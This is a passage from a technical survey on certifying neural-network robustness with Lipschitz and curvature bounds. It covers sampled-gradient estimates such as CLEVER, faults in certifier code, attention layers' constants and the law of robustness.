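A network of ten tanh layers with spectral norms of at most 1 has a β of at most 7.7. If each layer still had a β of 0.77 but had a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound would be about 403,000.

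Entesari and colleagues also prove an anchored version, which replaces some of the global constants with their values at the input. For dense MNIST networks of several depths, it lowered the average bounds on both L and β.

### The explicit formula for the second derivative

In their 2020 paper on second-order defenses, Singla and Feizi bound β without a composition rule. They write the second derivative of a score as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term combines three quantities for every unit in that layer: the activation's second derivative, the rate at which the value entering the unit changes with the network's input, and the rate at which the score changes with the unit's output.

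With one hidden layer, only the activation's second derivatives depend on the input. If w holds the difference between the output weights of the two classes, the margin has

∇²m = W₁ᵀ · diag(wᵢ·σ″(zᵢ)) · W₁,

where zᵢ is the value entering unit i and diag(…) is the matrix with these entries on its diagonal. Replacing each entry by its largest possible value gives a fixed matrix whose top eigenvalue bounds the upward curvature. Replacing each by its smallest possible value bounds the downward curvature in the same way.

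For the margin 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), this method returns 1.540, the exact β. The composition rule gives 0.770 × √5 = 1.721, because it uses only the Euclidean norm of the output weights, not which unit each weight belongs to. At the input (1, 0.5), the looser β lowers the quadratic certificate from 1.024 to 0.991. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the explicit bound is never larger than the composition bound.

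In deeper networks, the sensitivities also vary with the input and need their own bounds. Entesari and colleagues compared the two methods on a six-layer MNIST network, and their composition rule certified larger radii. The rule also handles convolutional layers without writing them out as matrices. It works for networks with several outputs and for those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

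Singla and Feizi's results were weaker for deeper networks, even when training penalized the curvature bound. The share of MNIST inputs for which they found a boundary point and proved it was the nearest fell from 44% with two layers to 23% with three and 20% with four. Certified accuracy fell from 69.79% to 57.78% and 53.19%. Certified accuracy for competing training methods based on interval propagation stayed near 45% at all three depths.

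### Training with a curvature penalty

Entesari and colleagues added their upper bound on β to the training loss. In 2024, they reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The Lipschitz-based method in the table rewards large certified radii during training. The last network in the table consists of layers built to be 1-Lipschitz.

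| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dense layers, standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six dense layers, Lipschitz-based | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Six dense layers, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Convolutional, standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, Lipschitz-based | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
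| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers, curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

A certified accuracy of 0% means the computed constants were too large to certify any test image at that radius. For the dense network, the penalty raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius from 0% to 52.09% without lowering clean accuracy. The convolutional network's clean accuracy started much higher but fell by almost 19 percentage points.

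The gains come from lower Lipschitz constants as well as lower curvature. The composition rule multiplies each layer's curvature by Lipschitz constants of other layers, so penalizing the result also reduces those constants. Lower curvature still mattered for the certificates. On the penalized dense network, the largest in the table at 4 million parameters, the quadratic certificate exceeded the Lipschitz certificate for every test image.

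In a separate experiment, Entesari and colleagues used the curvature bound β to prove both robustness and vulnerability. A six-layer network with a clean accuracy of 56.19% had a certified accuracy of 47.16% at radius 36/255. For another 645 of the 10,000 test images, all correctly classified, they proved that a successful attack exists within that radius. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the radius, therefore lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary attack left 48.46% of the images correctly classified, which lowers the upper limit to that figure.

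### Using the curvature at the input

The quadratic certificate uses the gradient at the input and a bound on curvature everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, also use the second derivative at the input, together with a Lipschitz constant L₃ that limits how fast the second derivative can change. For a perturbation of size r, the margin is then at least

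m − ‖g‖r − λr²/2 − L₃r³/6,

where λ is the size of the most negative eigenvalue of ∇²m at the input, or zero if there is none. They derive a layer-by-layer bound on L₃ for fully connected networks with smooth activations. They also prove that the new lower bound on the margin is at least as tight as the quadratic one when

r ≤ 3(β − λ)/L₃.

For the margin 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) at (1, 0.5), λ is 1.279 and L₃ is 4, so the condition holds only up to r = 0.195. The boundary is much farther away, and the cubic certificate is 0.886, smaller than the 1.024 from the quadratic formula. The extra information is more useful when software cuts the input region into many small pieces, so Entesari and Fazlyab build their bound into a branch-and-bound procedure.

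## Constants estimated from sampled gradients, and certificates that fail

Provable bounds on L and β become loose or slow to compute as networks grow. A gradient takes only one backward pass, even in a large network, so some researchers estimate L from many sampled gradients instead. If the estimate is too small, the resulting radius can extend past the decision boundary. A mathematically correct certifier can fail the same way if its code computes too small a constant.

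### How CLEVER computes a score

The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues rests on an estimate of the largest gradient norm of the margin in a ball B(x, R), which is the local Lipschitz constant. With the settings they used, the procedure for one rival class is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the gradient norm of the margin at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
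4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint, a, as the estimate of L.
5. Report m(x)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

With several rivals, the score is the smallest of the results.

Step 4 extrapolates beyond the largest gradient in the sample. Under a reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a batch maximum is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a, and no maximum exceeds a. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maxima converge to a limiting distribution as the batches grow, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, the only one that always has a finite upper endpoint.

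The theorem does not guarantee that such a limit exists, or that batches of 1,024 points come close to it. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The maxima of large enough batches therefore all equal the highest value, and no Weibull curve describes them. In statistical tests, the curve was compatible with the maxima for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and target. But a test on 500 observed maxima cannot detect a steep region that none of the samples reached.

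A successful attack at a distance smaller than the score proves that the score is too high. On ImageNet, this happened for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target class. For an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, even the mean score was too high. It was 3.31 for the least likely class, while an attack reached that class at a mean distance of 2.35.

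### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow supported the objection that an estimate of a bound is not a bound by presenting a classifier on which CLEVER fails completely. The classifier uses a staircase function to round every pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255, then passes the result to an ordinary network. Images stored with 256 brightness levels pass through the staircase unchanged, so attacks that use such images work as before. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the CLEVER score rises to its cap, R.

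If a staircase with steps of 0.1 rounds both inputs of the worked example, 2 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), the distance from (1, 0.5) to the decision boundary is still 1.118. With R = 5, the CLEVER score is 5, more than four times that distance.

A staircase has jumps, so it is not Lipschitz, and CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so CLEVER's 512,000 points contain about 1.6 billion values. If the ramps cover one part in 10¹² of each step, the chance that any of these values lands on a ramp is below 0.2%. The function now has a finite Lipschitz constant, up to 10¹² times that of the original network, but the samples almost certainly miss the ramps that produce it.

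Goodfellow called this an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Rounding can cause gradient masking without a staircase. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to 1, so the formula 1 − tanh² gives a slope of exactly zero.

### The reply and the second-order score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know what each layer does. The designers can run the staircase normally but compute the gradient as if it left its input unchanged, which is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. CLEVER also uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax. On an ImageNet network, the average score for a random target fell from 0.356 to 0.262 when they reduced the input's colour depth and to 0.278 when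 they applied JPEG compression, so these masking layers did not inflate the score.

This answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. The general objection still applies to masking that the user does not know about, which training can produce without any special layer. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a network trained on fast gradient sign attacks. The network classified 77% of images correctly under that attack and none under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, with the same limit of 8/255 per pixel.

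Gomes did not compute CLEVER scores, and this kind of masking does not necessarily raise them. In the masked networks, the loss rose sharply near the image and then fell again, so the gradients pointed in misleading directions but were not necessarily small. The Inception-v3 results are better evidence against treating CLEVER as a lower bound, because they come from a network that was not deliberately masked.

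The same paper introduces a second-order score for twice-differentiable classifiers. The theorem behind it is the quadratic certificate, capped at R, where β is the largest norm of the second derivative in the ball. The theorem is sound for Euclidean perturbations, but Weng and colleagues again estimate β by sampling points and fitting a Weibull distribution, so this score is also an estimate.

On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, the second-order score was the higher of the two for 82% of images against the runner-up class, 24% against a random class, and 46% against the least likely class. The runner-up result fits the condition derived earlier, under which the quadratic certificate tolerates a larger β when the margin is small. All the average scores were well below the average attack distances, which is encouraging but does not prove that any individual score is safe.

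### What a finite number of gradients can prove

The largest sampled gradient norm is only a lower bound on L, and without further assumptions no number of samples gives an upper bound. For Euclidean perturbations, take any finite set of sample points and choose another point z in the ball, with a radius s small enough that no sample lies within s of z. Now subtract from the margin the smooth bump

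A(1 − ‖y − z‖²/s²)² for ‖y − z‖ < s, and 0 elsewhere.

The bump and its gradient are zero at every sample, so the old and new margins give identical data. Any method that uses only these data, including a Weibull fit, must return the same estimate for both margins. But the bump's steepest slope is about 1.54A/s, which we can make as large as we like.

When the input has many dimensions, random samples can miss even a wide, gentle bump. Suppose the margin of a CIFAR-10 image is 2 throughout a ball of radius 5, apart from a bump with A = 3 and s = 2.5 whose edge touches x. The decision boundary is then 1.43 from x, and L is only 1.85. The bump has half the ball's radius but only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The chance that any of 512,000 random points falls inside it is below 10⁻⁹¹⁸, so CLEVER would almost certainly return 5.

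Beta-smoothness supplies the missing assumption. If every point of the ball lies within h of a sample, the gradient at any point differs from the gradient at the nearest sample by at most βh. Therefore

L(B(x, R)) ≤ largest sampled gradient norm + βh.

If x is the only sample, h equals R and the bound reduces to the earlier ‖g‖ + βR. In the worked example, β is 1.540, and 600 well-placed points are more than enough to cover the ball of radius 0.909 with h = 0.05. The bound on L is then at most 2.183 + 0.077 = 2.260, which certifies a radius of at least 0.878, compared with 0.909 from the exact local constant.

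The method fails for images because of the number of points it needs. Each sample covers a ball of radius h, and in d dimensions that ball has (h/R)ᵈ of the volume of the ball of radius R. Covering the larger ball therefore takes at least

(R/h)ᵈ

samples, in any norm. With h a tenth of R, a CIFAR-10 image needs at least 10³⁰⁷² samples, and even an MNIST image, with 784 pixels, needs 10⁷⁸⁴. Conversely, 512,000 samples cannot bring h below 0.995R. They reduce the term βh by less than half a percent compared with using the gradient at x alone.

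β also needs a proven upper bound. An estimate from sampled second derivatives can be too low, because the second derivative may be larger between the samples, and only a bound on the third derivative could limit how much larger. Bound propagation avoids this problem because it bounds the gradient over a whole region at once.

Estimated constants remain in use where proved ones are too large. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that reject suspicious inputs. The simpler one estimates a constant L′ from the input and a single perturbed copy. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with attacks of Euclidean size up to 0.1, it rejected every successful attack tested, along with about 30% of clean images. Its formal guarantee covered the 76% of attacks for which L′ was at least a threshold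 L\*. But L\* depends on the original clean image, which the researchers had and a deployed detector does not, so nobody can confirm the guarantee for an individual input in use.

### Programs that compute too small a constant

GloRo is a widely used method for training networks against a global Lipschitz bound. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) presents its deterministic guarantee as an advantage over randomized smoothing, which usually allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. But the paper's code computes spectral norms by power iteration, whose estimates approach the true norm from below.

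Gram iteration approaches it from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After n steps, it computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root n times then gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix. For a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 4 and the other by 2, with power iteration starting from (1, 1), the results are:

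| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.162 | 4.472 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.911 | 4.061 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.994 | 4.002 | 4 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only Gram iteration is safe to stop early. Power iteration can also converge to the wrong value. If it starts from (0, 1), it returns 2 at every step.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found more serious faults in the GloRo code. After each step of power iteration, the program divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a constant added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, this constant is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the computed norm is too low.

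To exploit this, they took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's Lipschitz constants stay essentially the same. But after enough repetitions, GloRo reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images despite their certificates. Someone could publish such a network and mislead anyone who checked it with GloRo.

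Because of a second bug, the program compared the top class only with classes whose scores differed from the top score. If all the scores were equal, it had no classes to compare and certified the prediction at any radius, although the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

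The last fault comes from floating-point arithmetic, which stores only a limited number of digits. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest number the format stores at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified everything.

### Formally verified certifiers

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny and proved that the code meets its specification, given a few standard mathematical facts taken as axioms. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error, and it rounds square roots up.

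The table shows its results on networks trained with GloRo. The last column gives the time to compute the Lipschitz bounds, after which each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, verified program | Certified accuracy, GloRo program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
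| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The verified program certifies almost as many images as GloRo, so GloRo's faults barely change the totals on honestly trained networks. Verification matters most when someone may have chosen the weights to produce false certificates. The program handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, the fixed numbers that layers usually add to their outputs.

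Its proof also treats the network as if it used exact real numbers, although networks run in floating-point arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* shows that attackers can exploit the difference. It searches among rounding errors and finds adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models, whose certificates are exact in theory, and inside a radius from a prominent network verifier. As a remedy, it proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

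*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that formally verified certifiers can also fail. Even if a certifier is correct for exact arithmetic, someone who controls the network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The paper presents the first Lipschitz-based check that is sound for networks run in floating-point arithmetic, and reports little loss of certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10.

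A certificate can use the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and allow for rounding separately. The check does not use a Lipschitz constant of the rounded network because, as Goodfellow pointed out, rounding turns any non-constant function into one with jumps. If rounding changes each score by at most e anywhere in the ball, it can reduce the margin by up to 2e at the input and by up to another 2e at the perturbed input. The radius (m − 4e)/L is then sound for the computed margin m, provided the program also rounds this calculation safely.

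### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. Their method, ProxC, adds noise to an input once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run randomized smoothing on a few hundred clean, unlabelled images to find those it cannot certify, because only their predictions can change within the radius. They then choose the lowest threshold at which ProxC approves uncertified images rarely enough, after correcting for possible attacks on future inputs.

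The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. The experiments, which included a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, used a limit set so that at most 5% of inputs would both have a changed prediction and be approved.

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy, randomized smoothing | Accuracy with approval, ProxC | False approvals, ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
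| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |

ProxC needs 51 forward passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label, while randomized smoothing needs 2,000. The two accuracy columns measure different things, because randomized smoothing gives a high-probability guarantee for each image, but ProxC's approval of an image proves nothing about that image.

The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, not just of approved ones. At a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of images, so the limit would allow almost 9% of its approvals to be false. The rate can be higher within a single class, or if new images differ from those used to set the threshold. ProxC allows for an attacker who alters each image within the radius, but assumes that the attacker does not choose which images arrive. An attacker who can may look for images on which it fails.

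## How large the Lipschitz constants of trained networks are

A Lipschitz certificate is useful only if the network's constant is finite and small compared with its margins. Most standard layers have a finite constant, and the attention layers of transformers are the main exception.

### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of n vectors called tokens, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. A self-attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a learned matrix V. In the average that replaces token xᵢ, the weight on token xⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵢ·Axⱼ), where A is another learned matrix. These weights change with the input, unlike the fixed weights of a linear layer.

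Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓₚ norm. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the weights are proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If the first token is 0, it gives every token the same weight, so its output is the plain average. The slope of that output with respect to the first token is then

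(variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

For the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The slope has no upper bound because s can be arbitrarily large. With s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to about 99, because almost all the attention weight shifts to the token with the value 100.

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. It is continuously differentiable, so it has a steepest slope on any closed and bounded region, such as all tokens with entries between 0 and 1. The drawback, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that the constant then depends on the range of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for transformers assume bounded inputs, and considers this a minor limitation because real inputs are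 bounded.

Most transformers also rescale their tokens before attention. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the attention layer then receives only tokens whose length is below a limit that depends on the network's weights.

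Brau and colleagues note that the division in layer normalization amplifies changes without limit as a token's entries become equal. Software usually prevents this by adding a small number to the variance. If that number is 10⁻⁵, the amplification is at most 1/√10⁻⁵ ≈ 316 times the learned scale. A transformer that normalizes its tokens this way before every attention layer has a finite global Lipschitz constant, because each step is Lipschitz on the inputs it can receive, but the size of that constant is still a problem.

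### How fast attention bounds grow

For n tokens of Euclidean length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention layer is at most

√3 · ‖V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

This bound grows like √n with sequence length and like R² with the size of the tokens. If V and A have spectral norm 1, the bound for a sequence of 100 tokens is 39 when R = 1 and about 3,470 when R = 10. A transformer has many such layers, and their bounds multiply.

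Some inputs do produce the growth with √n, so it is not an artifact of a loose proof. When V is the identity matrix, these inputs give a constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, provided n is at most 1 + exp(2R²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, R²γ is roughly 100 to 1,000, so the condition holds for any realistic sequence. Other inputs give much smaller constants. If all the tokens are identical, the constant is 1 for any sequence length.

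Castin and colleagues then measured the steepest slope of individual attention layers on real text, using extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the slope grew roughly as n^¼, where n is the number of tokens, so making a text 16 times as long doubled the slope. On inputs designed to be difficult, the same increase in length quadrupled it. In the pretrained GPT-2, the slope could grow faster than √n, apparently because the size of the tokens varied with the length of the text. These measurements come from sampled inputs, so they describe typical behaviour and give no upper bound.

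*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proposes a new proved bound on the local Lipschitz constant of transformers. But in 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Measured slopes and proved bounds

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector for networks trained without any attempt to control that constant. The lower bound is the largest norm, over the training inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of all the scores. The upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms.

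They first tried this on a task small enough to check. They drew points from three overlapping classes in a square with sides of length 10 and trained a ReLU network until it labelled every training point correctly. The gradients at the training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, and the product gave an upper bound of 389.1. They then computed the gradient at a million points spread over the whole square and found a maximum of 144.2. The lower bound was within 6% of that maximum, and the upper bound was 2.7 times that maximum.

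The two bounds are much farther apart in large networks. Khromov and Singh computed gradients at 200,000 ImageNet images for ResNet50, a 50-layer image network. By the end of training, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower one. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, which they attribute to the network's depth. A certificate based on the product would have a radius about 10⁴⁰ times smaller than one based on the largest sampled gradient, but only the smaller radius would be proven.

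The lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant also grew during training. On MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits, the lower bound grew 63-fold in a network with 256 units per hidden layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. The upper bounds grew 66-fold and 10-fold, respectively. The constants also grew in training with squared error, which doesn't reward ever larger scores as cross-entropy loss does, so that reward probably isn't the only cause of the growth. These increases alone don't show that the networks became less robust, because the certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, and margins also grow during training.

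Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, report a similar gap for language models. They constrained the weight matrices throughout training and replaced the parts of the transformer that have no global Lipschitz constant, so that they could compute an upper bound on the constant of the whole model. They measured changes by the root-mean-square size of the most altered token. The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

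| Model | Proved upper bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4% |

Dividing any realistic margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius far below the precision of computer arithmetic. Newhouse and colleagues suspect the bound is loose. When they ran the model on 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it seemed to operate far from the worst case. Other inputs could still produce larger activations.

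Small networks with a low proved bound on their Lipschitz constant can also resist attacks better. Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both classified about 45% of clean images correctly. One had an upper bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. As the Euclidean size of the attacks increased, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly.

### How far to trust the lower bound

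Khromov and Singh argue that the largest sampled gradient is much closer to the true constant than the product is. They distinguish the global constant from an "effective" one, which covers only realistic inputs and their surroundings, and they offer several checks on the effective constant:

- On MNIST1D, they added the test set and random blends of training and test examples. The largest gradient norm stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.
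- For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradient norms and blended them into a million new inputs. The gradient norms of these blends were higher than those of ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two.
- Adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images, and MNIST1D inputs unlike the training data, raised the lower bound only slightly.

A possible reason comes from the toy task, where the slope was steepest near the decision boundary and the boundary was close to the training points, so gradients at those points were nearly at the maximum.

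The sampled value is good evidence about the typical size of the constant. Even if it is wrong by a factor of two, it still describes ResNet50 far better than a product that is 40 orders of magnitude higher. In a certificate, however, the same error would double the radius, which could then extend past the decision boundary.

None of the checks rules out such an error, because they all rely on a finite number of sampled gradients. Blends of two photographs are also a poor substitute for the perturbation ball around one photograph, which a certificate has to cover. In addition, an attacker can choose inputs that are unlikely under the data distribution.

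### A large margin that vanishes quickly

The gap between the bounds leaves open whether ordinary networks have small constants that nobody can prove. For the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, the constant is large. Its margin fell from 10.2 at one image to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. The margin's constant is therefore at least about 146 on any region that contains both the image and that boundary point, and even the exact constant could not certify a radius larger than about 0.07.

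If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance is the same as changing one colour value of one pixel by 18 brightness levels out of 255. A tighter bound would not help much with this image, because the boundary is very close.

The second network in the comparison has a score vector with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its guaranteed radius was about 0.24, which implies a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. That margin is a thirtieth of ResNet-56's, yet the guaranteed radius is more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's prediction changes.

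### Network width and label noise

The constant also depends on the size of the network, but not in a simple way. As networks trained on the same data get wider, the test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which the network can fit every training label.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. The networks' steepness rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then declined, closely following the test error. The product of spectral norms in these networks followed the same pattern, as did the steepness of vision transformers.

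Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root-mean-square of the gradient norms at the training inputs, not their maximum. If 99 gradient norms are 1 and one is 100, the root-mean-square is about 10, while the Lipschitz constant is at least 100. The measure can therefore be much too low for a certificate, even at the inputs used to compute it. But Khromov and Singh found a similar peak in the largest gradient norm when they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, so the pattern does not depend on averaging.

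Gamba and colleagues link the decline to how quickly wide networks learn. Networks near the threshold needed long training to fit all the labels and kept getting steeper throughout. Much wider networks fitted the labels in fewer passes through the data, and their weights ended closer to their starting values. The researchers also proved that

average of ‖∇ₓF‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖₂² / s²) × average of ‖∇_wF‖²,

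where ∇ₓ and ∇_w are the gradients with respect to the input and the weights, W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and s is the length of the shortest training input. If training finds weights to which the scores are not very sensitive, the scores cannot be very sensitive to the training inputs either, unless the first layer's weights are large.

Noisy labels raise a network's Lipschitz constant only as long as the network can fit them. When Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the constant first rose with the share of shuffled labels, because the network had to separate similar images with different labels. It then fell once there was too much noise for the network to fit. If every label is +1 or −1 at random, the best prediction for a new input is 0 everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

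These results suggest that widening a network need not increase its Lipschitz constant and can reduce it. The certified radius grows only if the margins shrink proportionally less than the constant, and the curves for the constant alone do not show whether this happens.

### A lower limit for networks that fit noisy labels

Theory gives one reason why small networks that fit their training data tend to be steep. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1. If the average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

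L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. The theorem has three premises:

- The output changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
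- The labels are noisy, so σ² is greater than zero.

Isoperimetry means that any Lipschitz function is close to its average at almost all inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of differing from the average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With c = 1, L = 1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the chance of a difference of 0.1 or more is less than one in two million. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property when suitably scaled.

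To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are random, about half +1 and half −1. A function that fits them must be near +1 at half of the inputs and near −1 at the rest, so it is far from its average on at least one of these halves. Ignoring constants, the chance that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is this far from its average at all the inputs in that half is about exp(−nd/L²). Among N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of exp(p) functions, so a fit is unlikely unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

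Multiplying the scores by a constant does not avoid this limit, because the scores have to match labels of a fixed size. With about as many parameters as training examples, L must be of order √d. Keeping L at a fixed size takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A model with 1.54 million parameters would therefore have √(nd/p) = 10. This estimate ignores the unknown constants and assumes that the data's effective dimension is the full 3,072.

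Images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Assuming that the effective dimension of ImageNet is about a hundredth of its pixel count, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, though they call their application to real data "highly speculative". Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters.

The lower bound cannot be improved much in general, because for any p from about n to nd, Bubeck and Sellke describe functions that fit the data with a Lipschitz constant close to it. But having enough parameters does not guarantee a small constant, because training may find a much steeper function. The bound also does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise.

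*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, on the order of n parameters may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), that line of work includes a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for inputs from any bounded region. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so without isoperimetry the bound hardly restricts image classifiers. *Does Order Matter* also reports an extension from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

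### Well-separated classes permit a small constant

If the classes do not overlap, a perfectly accurate classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest max-norm distances between examples from different classes in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

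| Max-norm distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
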